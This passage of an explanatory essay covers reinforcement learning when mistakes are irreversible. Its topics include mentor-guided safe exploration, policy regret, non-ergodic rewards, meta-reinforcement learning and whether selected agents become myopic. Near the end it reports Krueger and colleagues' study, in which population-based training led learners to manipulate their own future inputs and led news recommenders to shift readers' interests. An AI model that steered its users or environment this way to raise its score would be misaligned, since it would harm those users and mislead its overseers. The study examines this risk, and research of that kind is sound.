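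The proof shows that Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the agent could still enter a trap when it acts on its own beliefs. Kosoy had earlier proposed a stricter agent that takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there. This works if the number of states is finite, but in a history that never repeats, the agent would have to ask the mentor at every step.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case by letting the agent apply what it has learned in one state to similar states, with less confidence the more the states differ, and ask the mentor when a situation is unfamiliar. The paper compares the agent with the mentor's own history from the same starting state, so a fatal mistake by the agent counts in full. It proves that both the average loss per step and the rate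 of questions go to zero as the run gets longer, with infinitely many states and no resets. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had left open whether any algorithm could do this when actions are irreversible and the agent has a single attempt.

The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. If the states vary along n dimensions, the bound on total regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With one dimension, halving the bound on the average loss takes 16 times as many steps. With ten dimensions, which is still few for a walking robot, it takes 2²², or about 4.2 million, times as many.

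Cohen and colleagues compared the mentor to parents, who try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that she might break an arm, which heals, but not her neck. By the time the child is alone, she should know enough to recognize what is too dangerous to try. Like a simulator, the mentor provides knowledge that the agent could not safely collect itself, and both approaches fail if that knowledge is wrong.

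### What a different past would have earned

Plaut and colleagues judged their agent against a separate history, which many definitions of regret don't use. Jaksch and colleagues pointed out that some earlier work had measured regret along the learner's own path, and that an agent that maximizes only immediate rewards can then have zero regret without ever reaching the states with the best rewards.

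Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) made the same distinction for bandits in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Let rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward at step t, which may depend on every action so far. Ordinary regret compares the agent's total with

max over a of Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a),

which changes only the current action at each step and keeps the agent's actual past. Policy regret compares it with

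max over a of Σ rₜ(a, …, a),

which is what the agent would have earned by taking the same action from the beginning. After 1,000 steps behind the wrong door, the ordinary regret is 1, because only the first choice could have made a difference. The policy regret is 1,000.

The doors example also shows why no learner can keep policy regret low in general. If the first action determines all later rewards, the learner cannot recover from a wrong choice. The loss can also be large without irreversible actions. Jaksch and colleagues cite a proof that an opponent who sets the rewards in response to the learner's history can make the loss grow in proportion to T.

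Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed that a guarantee is possible if the environment has limited memory, meaning that each reward depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The agent divides its history into blocks of τ steps, repeats one action throughout each block, and treats the block's average reward as the result of a single pull in an ordinary bandit problem. Actions from earlier blocks can affect only the first m steps of the current one, which is 3 per cent of the steps when m = 3 and τ = 100.

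Longer blocks reduce this contamination but leave fewer pulls to learn from. For a standard bandit method, the two sources of regret grow roughly as mT/τ and √(τT). If τ is about T^(1/3), both grow as T^(2/3), so halving the average regret takes eight times as many steps, compared with four times as many in an ordinary bandit problem. The manufacturer that keeps a bolder driving style until other drivers have adjusted is using the same method and also needs an upper limit on how long the drivers remember.

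### One life and the average life

Averages can mislead even when trials have no lasting consequences. Suppose a policy stakes all the agent's savings in each of 100 rounds, and each round multiplies them by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The expected savings grow by 5 per cent per round, to about 131 times the original amount. But a run with 50 good and 50 bad rounds leaves only (1.5 × 0.6)⁵⁰, or about half a per cent, of that amount. A few extremely lucky runs account for the high average.

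An engineer who used a perfect simulator to rank policies by average final savings would therefore choose one that ruins almost everyone who follows it. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call rewards non-ergodic when the average over many runs differs from the average within one long run. They argue that expected return is then the wrong objective for anyone who cares about how an individual agent performs.

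The engineer can fix this by scoring policies on logarithmic growth. The average logarithm of the two multipliers is about −0.05, so the policy would score worse than one that keeps its savings. The simulator can still turn the problem into one of selection, as long as the score measures what happens in a single life.

### Robots without resets

Researchers who study learning without resets also have to specify what they are scoring. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced EARL, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks with few resets, in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*. One score measures how well the learned policy performs when tested from a starting state, and another measures the reward the robot collects over its whole lifetime. A robot can get a good first score after years of clumsy practice, but the reward it missed during those years lowers the second. Sharma and colleagues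 found that standard methods, and several designed for learning with few resets, did worse as resets became rarer.

A robot without resets may stop seeing the situations it needs to practise. If it pushes a mug into a corner, all its later experience is of a mug in a corner. A common remedy is to train a second policy that puts things back, so that the robot alternates between doing the task and undoing it. This takes time away from the task, and it cannot repair a broken mug.

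Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied a more extreme case in *You Only Live Once*. An agent with data from earlier experience has to complete a task once, in an unfamiliar situation, without help. For example, a robot that practised crossing an empty room might now find the way blocked. Their method rewards the agent for returning to states like those in its earlier data, especially those that seem closer to success. They reported that methods of this kind were 20 to 60 per cent more successful because they recovered from unfamiliar states more quickly. The agent still needs previous experience of a similar task, and recovery has to be possible.

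### Learning as endless adaptation

If conditions keep changing, even a perfect search for the best fixed policy may find one that is soon out of date. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), David Abel and colleagues proposed treating learning as endless adaptation rather than as finding a solution. They call a problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. A robot whose ankle keeps wearing down faces such a problem if no fixed rule available to it can handle every stage of wear. Whether a problem is continual depends on which agents are available, because a sufficiently complicated fixed policy could include all the necessary adjustments from the start.

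Abel and colleagues repeated the criticism in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Hamidi and Deacon replied in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) that anyone who wants to replace search with adaptation should look at evolution, which the earlier paper hardly used. Evolution has produced many ways of flying without converging on one. Organisms also change their surroundings, so the problem changes along with the solutions, and a search with a definite end point is a poor description of the process.

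Hamidi and Deacon draw on algorithms in which candidates compete only with others in the same niche. A robot might keep separate gaits for ice, carpet and a damaged leg, even if one is much slower than the rest. If an ankle fails, the slow gait may be the only one that works. They do not claim that adaptation is always better. They think searching ahead may be quick and efficient if an agent has an accurate model, can represent the possible solutions and can check them with little effort.

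They also argue that this kind of selection could happen within one lifetime. The immune system does something similar when it generates varied antibodies and multiplies the useful ones. For the brain, they cite proposals in which patterns of neural activity copy themselves, vary and compete, though they acknowledge that such mechanisms are hypothetical. In one of the models, a fixed rule translates each pattern into a solution to a puzzle, and patterns with better solutions spread. This gives the brain many separate trials only because it can score a solution without acting on it. An agent that has to go through a door to learn its value can't score that choice in advance, however long it adapts.

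### Learning from live users

Some commercial systems do learn while people are using them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described one in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and at the time handled more than 400 million requests a day. The company released a version, recorded which suggestions users accepted, updated the model with a policy-gradient method (the family that includes REINFORCE) and released the updated model. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took one and a half to two hours.

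To illustrate the reward, Cursor supposed that the model should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

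Many similar users can replace resets here because each request is nearly a fresh start. A bad suggestion to one programmer doesn't affect the next programmer's work, so the company can compare versions as an engineer compares gaits on identical robots. But every rejected suggestion interrupts a real person, and these losses count during learning, as they do in Demski's control problems.

The substitution works less well for effects that build up. A programmer who has seen too many bad suggestions may start ignoring good ones, and an accepted suggestion stays in the program and affects later requests. If these effects last a month, the company has to keep users on the same version for a month to measure them, however many users it has. Effects that spread between users are even harder to measure, because a suggestion that one programmer accepts also affects teammates who share the code.

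## Selecting agents that go on learning

Cursor's model improves because its developers keep retraining it on the reactions of live users. When Demski asked how anyone would apply evolution to online learning, Ofer proposed using it beforehand, to produce a system that is already good at learning online. Selection would be based on how well each candidate does on many other learning tasks that have either records, such as past stock prices, or a simulator, such as Atari games or a robotic arm that moves boxes. For an environment that nobody can simulate, Ofer likewise proposed selecting on tasks that have a simulator and then using the winner in that environment.

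According to this reply, a simulator does turn control into selection, but the agents are selected for their skill at control. The robot on the hillside still gets only one descent, but it now starts with a way of learning that did well on thousands of simulated hillsides.

### Two loops

Ofer's proposal has an outer loop, which compares candidates, and an inner loop, in which one candidate adapts to one task. Let θ stand for everything about a candidate that stays fixed during a task, such as the weights of a network. The candidate starts each task M with an empty memory and acts for a set time, using whatever it has observed so far. If G(θ, M) is the total reward it collects, its score is

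J(θ) = the average of G(θ, M) over the training tasks.

This is a fitness function, and an engineer can maximize it with an evolution strategy or any other search method, just as with a fixed gait. Because G includes the reward the candidate loses while learning how the task works, every mistake within a task counts, and the candidate faces a control problem. The engineer faces a selection problem, because nothing carries over between tasks and a bad candidate wastes only computation. A learner will score low if it experiments recklessly or never experiments when it should. Researchers call this kind of training meta-training.

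### A network that learns in its memory

Three years before Demski and Ofer's exchange, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, had meta-trained a recurrent network, a neural network with a memory that it updates at every step. Their program works as follows:

1. It draws a task at random, such as a gambling machine with its own payoff probabilities.
2. The network plays several episodes of that task, which together make up a trial. At each step it receives the current state, its own last action, the reward for that action and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended.
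3. At the end of an episode, the environment resets but the network keeps its memory.
4. At the end of the trial, the program wipes the memory and draws a new task.
5. After a batch of trials, a policy-gradient method adjusts the weights to increase the total reward per trial.

The weights stop changing after training, so any improvement during a new trial must come from the network's memory.

A slot machine with two arms shows how such a network comes to explore. Suppose the left arm pays a coin with probability 0.6 in every task. The right arm pays with probability 0.9 in half the tasks and 0.1 in the rest, averaging 0.5. If the program wiped the network's memory after every pull, training would produce a network that always pulls the left arm.

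Now let the memory last for ten pulls, and let training count all ten. A network that always pulls left earns 6 coins on average. Another network tries the right arm once, stays with it if it pays and otherwise switches to the left arm for good. When the right arm is good, each later pull earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87 coins on average. When it is bad, each later pull earns 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.55. The average of the two is 0.71, so the second network earns

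0.5 + 9 × 0.71 = 6.89 coins.

Early in training, the network pulls arms mostly at random. In some trials it happens to start with the right arm and stay there after a win. Trials that follow this whole pattern have higher totals on average, so training strengthens all of it, including the first pull, which by itself earns a tenth of a coin less than pulling left. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that the need to explore is implicit in the aim of collecting as much reward as possible over several episodes. With two pulls per trial instead of ten, trying the right arm earns 1.21 coins and always pulling left earns 1.20, so training barely favors exploration.

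Duan and colleagues compared their networks with hand-designed methods. On machines with five arms and ten pulls, the network won 6.7 coins on average. Random pulling won 5.0, and the Gittins index, which is the Bayes-optimal method when play goes on forever with discounting, won 6.6. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network won 438.9 coins, fewer than the Gittins index's 463.7. When the researchers instead trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore represent a better way of learning, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

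The pattern was similar in random environments with ten states and five actions, where actions also change the agent's situation. Over ten episodes, the network collected 156.2 points and UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, collected 146.6. Over 100 episodes, UCRL2 collected more, with 1,942.1 points to the network's 1,913.7. Ten episodes are too few to estimate everything about such an environment, and Duan and colleagues thought their network did well because it stopped exploring sooner.

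### What the memory keeps track of

The score J(θ) has the same form as the score a Bayesian agent gives its policies, except that the share of each kind of task in training replaces the prior. A network that maximizes J(θ) should therefore behave like a Bayesian learner whose prior matches those shares.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, each lasting 20 steps and simple enough for them to calculate the best possible behaviour. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal learner.

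Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of learner remember. With two arms that each either give a reward or don't, a Bayes-optimal player needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses on each arm. The researchers trained one network to translate the meta-trained network's memory into the Bayesian learner's, and another to translate the other way. They checked whether the translated memory led to the same behaviour. Translating into the Bayesian learner's memory worked well, but translating the other way was less reliable. They suspected that the meta-trained network stores more than it needs. For example, its state after heads, tails, heads may differ from its state after tails, heads, heads, although the counts are the same.

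A network that keeps such counts can learn without searching, even though a search produced it. Demski noted in a later post that a selected agent might steer towards its goal with simple rules, as a thermostat does, instead of comparing possible plans.

Mikulik and colleagues cautioned that their result depends on the network being able to represent the best learner and on training finding it. Training failed to find it on Duan and colleagues' 50-armed machine. Even the best learner would be optimal only for tasks like those in training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew exactly how uncertain they should be. On the two-armed machine above, the left arm paid with probability 0.6 in every training task, so losses on it gave no information about the arm. A learner that is optimal for those tasks could lose 20 times in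 a row on a broken left arm and keep pulling it. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* describes changes to meta-training that make agents behave differently when they recognize that they lack knowledge.

However, a selected agent can avoid some irreversible mistakes within its training distribution. Suppose the two locked doors appear in thousands of simulated buildings, and the door with the reward has the more worn handle in 90 per cent of them. Selection will favour agents that choose the worn handle, and in similar buildings they will be right nine times out of ten without trying either door first. If the doors look the same, meta-training cannot raise their chances above one half.

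### Tests outside the training tasks

Ofer's proposal requires the selected agent to learn in an environment that the outer loop never used. Some researchers select the learning rule itself, the formula for updating an agent's weights. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) reports that agents using a rule trained only on toy environments also learned to play Atari games, with non-trivial scores.

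*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) did this on a much larger scale, with a population of agents in many complex environments. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the resulting rule beat hand-designed rules on the Atari games. It also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, game environments that were not used to discover it. A rule discovered in a more varied set of environments did better still.

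This is good evidence that selection can find a learning method that works beyond its training tasks. It is weaker evidence for the robot on the hillside, because the outer loop selected a rule for training agents, not an agent that adapts within a few attempts. The discovered rule trains agents to predict the near future, including whether a large reward is coming, which is relevant to Demski's conjecture that learning to act needs a predictive part. But the researchers had designed the agents to make predictions of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rule could do as well without predictions.

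Language models are a closer parallel to RL², since a model can use the text of its earlier attempts as memory. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. A model gets three attempts at each puzzle or opponent and sees the full record of its earlier attempts. Its reward is the number of successes.

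Suppose a model has three attempts, fails the first, learns something from the failure and succeeds on the other two. If its reward is 2 and the average in its group of runs is 1, GRPO gives the run an advantage of +1. It applies this advantage to every token, including the moves in the failed attempt, which training on single attempts would have discouraged.

The researchers then tested the models on two games left out of training: finding a way through an unknown maze, and Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence. A model with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, and did much better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also trained models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and performance rose consistently with model size.

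These agents still depend on resets. Each attempt puts the model back at the start of the same maze, so a wrong turn can ruin at most one of its three attempts. Lin and colleagues limited each task to three attempts because the models could not hold a much longer record.

Robotics results are less encouraging. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that must work out their task from their own experience. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, every method had difficulty with entirely new environments, although more varied training helped.

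### How far ahead a selected agent looks

Demski doubted that Ofer's proposal would produce full agents, which use every channel of influence over what they are optimizing, partly because of the training data. When an agent learns to trade on past stock prices, its own orders never move the price. Suppose it sees that a share at 100 will soon be worth 101, and buys a large number. At the recorded prices, it earns 1 per share. If its order in a real market pushes the price up to 102 before the purchase is complete, it may pay more than the share will be worth.

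He also pointed out that training on many separate tasks gives an agent no incentive to improve its results across tasks. Learning how to learn takes a lot of data, so he expected engineers to cut long scenarios into many short episodes, which would make the agent myopic.

Demski's more general objection was about credit assignment. A selection process credits each candidate with the feedback that arrives while it is running, which he called "a myopic assumption". If a candidate's behaviour has effects after its turn is over, the process either ignores those effects or credits them to another candidate.

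RL² extends this limit to the end of the trial, so its network gets credit for effects on later episodes in the same trial but not for effects after it. Suppose a robot can take long strides at 1 metre per second, which destroy its ankle after ten hours, or short strides at 0.9 metres per second, which do no damage. In a one-hour trial, long strides cover 3,600 metres and short ones 3,240, so selection favours long strides. Over 100 hours, the robot would cover 36,000 metres with long strides and 324,000 with short ones. The engineer can select for short strides by running 100-hour trials, but each trial takes 100 times as much simulation.

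Demski's objection therefore has little force if the engineer knows how long the effects of an action last and can simulate that much time. It matters much more in an environment where events from arbitrarily long ago can turn out to be important. Demski distinguished this from the problem of rare feedback, as in chess, where a player may get only one result per game but each game is a fresh start. He also did not claim to know that selection would produce myopic agents, and said he would not be confident enough to rely on it for safety.

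### When a whole population shares the benefit

Ofer tried to show that evolution is less likely than gradient descent to produce myopia. He limited his argument to cases where a model's behaviour affects the examples it receives later, which excludes recorded stock prices and Atari games that start afresh each time.

In Ofer's example, a model has to predict labels one after another. The first label is random, so no model can predict it better than chance. But if a parameter, θ₈, is large, the model's first prediction makes the second example easier. The parameter has no effect on the second prediction. Gradient descent gets no signal to increase θ₈, because a larger value would not reduce the error on the current example at either step. Ofer expected evolution to increase it, since models with a large θ₈ should do better on the second example.

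Demski asked why models with a large θ₈ would do better than the others. He pictured a population of models that all face the same sequence of examples and combine their predictions. If enough of them have a large θ₈, the second example becomes easier for every model, and accuracy rises from, say, 50 to 70 per cent. Models with a small θ₈ benefit equally, so they are just as likely to survive, and the large value does not spread. Ofer agreed that this was the setup he had in mind and withdrew the example. He said he had been thinking of a theoretical training algorithm and had wrongly assumed that the same argument would hold for many evolutionary ones.

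The behaviour Ofer expected did appear in a slightly different setup. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, used population-based training, which combines both loops. Several learners train in parallel, each by an ordinary method such as gradient descent. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

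In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both have a mean of zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero for both has an expected squared error of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has an expected squared error of about 1.25, all of it from the second number.

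Gradient descent alone did not find this trick, because predicting zero gives the smallest error at any single step. With population-based training, the learners often found it, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of selection.

Each learner had its own copy of the environment, which is the important difference from Ofer's example. When a learner made its next step easier, only that learner benefited, so it outscored the others and the program copied it. If all the learners had shared one environment, the trick would have removed the error on the first number for everyone. The learner responsible would have had an error of 1.25 and the rest 1, so selection would have worked against that learner.

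Krueger and colleagues confirmed this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each inherited the effects of another learner's behaviour. The trick then nearly disappeared.

The other test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. Compared with defecting, cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The learners used REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, which counts only the present reward, so they should have defected. They did so without the outer loop, but many learned to cooperate with population-based training as the outer loop.

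This happened even when the program selected learners after every step, using only that step's reward. An agent that cooperates now usually cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. A learner that switches to defecting gains half a point at first, but from the next step on it scores half a point less than the cooperators. Q-learning with a discount rate of zero sometimes learned to cooperate without any outer loop. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only after the researchers had arranged favourable starting conditions.

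Scoring a learner over short stretches therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be myopic. In these tests, each score covered a single step or a short interval, but nothing reset the environment in between, so the stretches were not true episodes. Selection could respond to effects that carried over from one stretch to the next, as long as they fell on the learner that had caused them.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simple model of a news site, where showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic and may affect whether they return. The program selected recommenders for how accurately they predicted clicks. Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner and also changed the readers' interests more. Moving recommenders between copies of the site did not prevent this. The researchers thought moving them was unsuitable here because the copies become different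 over time, so what works on one may not work on another.

A real news site has only one readership. To give each recommender its own copy, the owner would have to simulate the readers or divide them into groups that don't influence one another. Ofer's original expectation is therefore most nearly right when selection takes place across many separate environments, such as those a simulator provides.

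### Learners produced by natural selection

Natural selection produced animals that learn during a single life, and it did so without a simulator. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes natural selection as a slow outer loop that trains a much faster inner one. The essay compares the outer loop to running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, so the owner never learns which of millions of decisions mattered. Across many businesses, however, good decisions will be more common among the survivors.

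Evolution's crude feedback was enough to produce the human brain. Evolution plays no further part in what a person learns once they are alive, yet people can plan decades ahead and prepare for events that happen less than once in a lifetime. Selection can therefore produce agents that cope with having only one history, in which many mistakes are permanent.

This does not show that engineers can do the same with a feasible amount of computation. Evolution required an enormous number of organisms, each tested in the real world. They had no simulator errors to exploit, but the ones that failed actually died.

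A selected learner may not pursue what the outer loop scored it on. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describing organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". For example, the sex drive spread because it led to offspring, but people who use contraception act on it while trying not to have any.

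Animals also had a long time to evolve responses to the dangers they would meet. A young goat that backs away from a cliff edge doesn't need to fall to learn that cliffs are dangerous, because selection has removed many goats that were less careful. A person who picks up radioactive metal has no such protection, since the metal can look and feel like any other.
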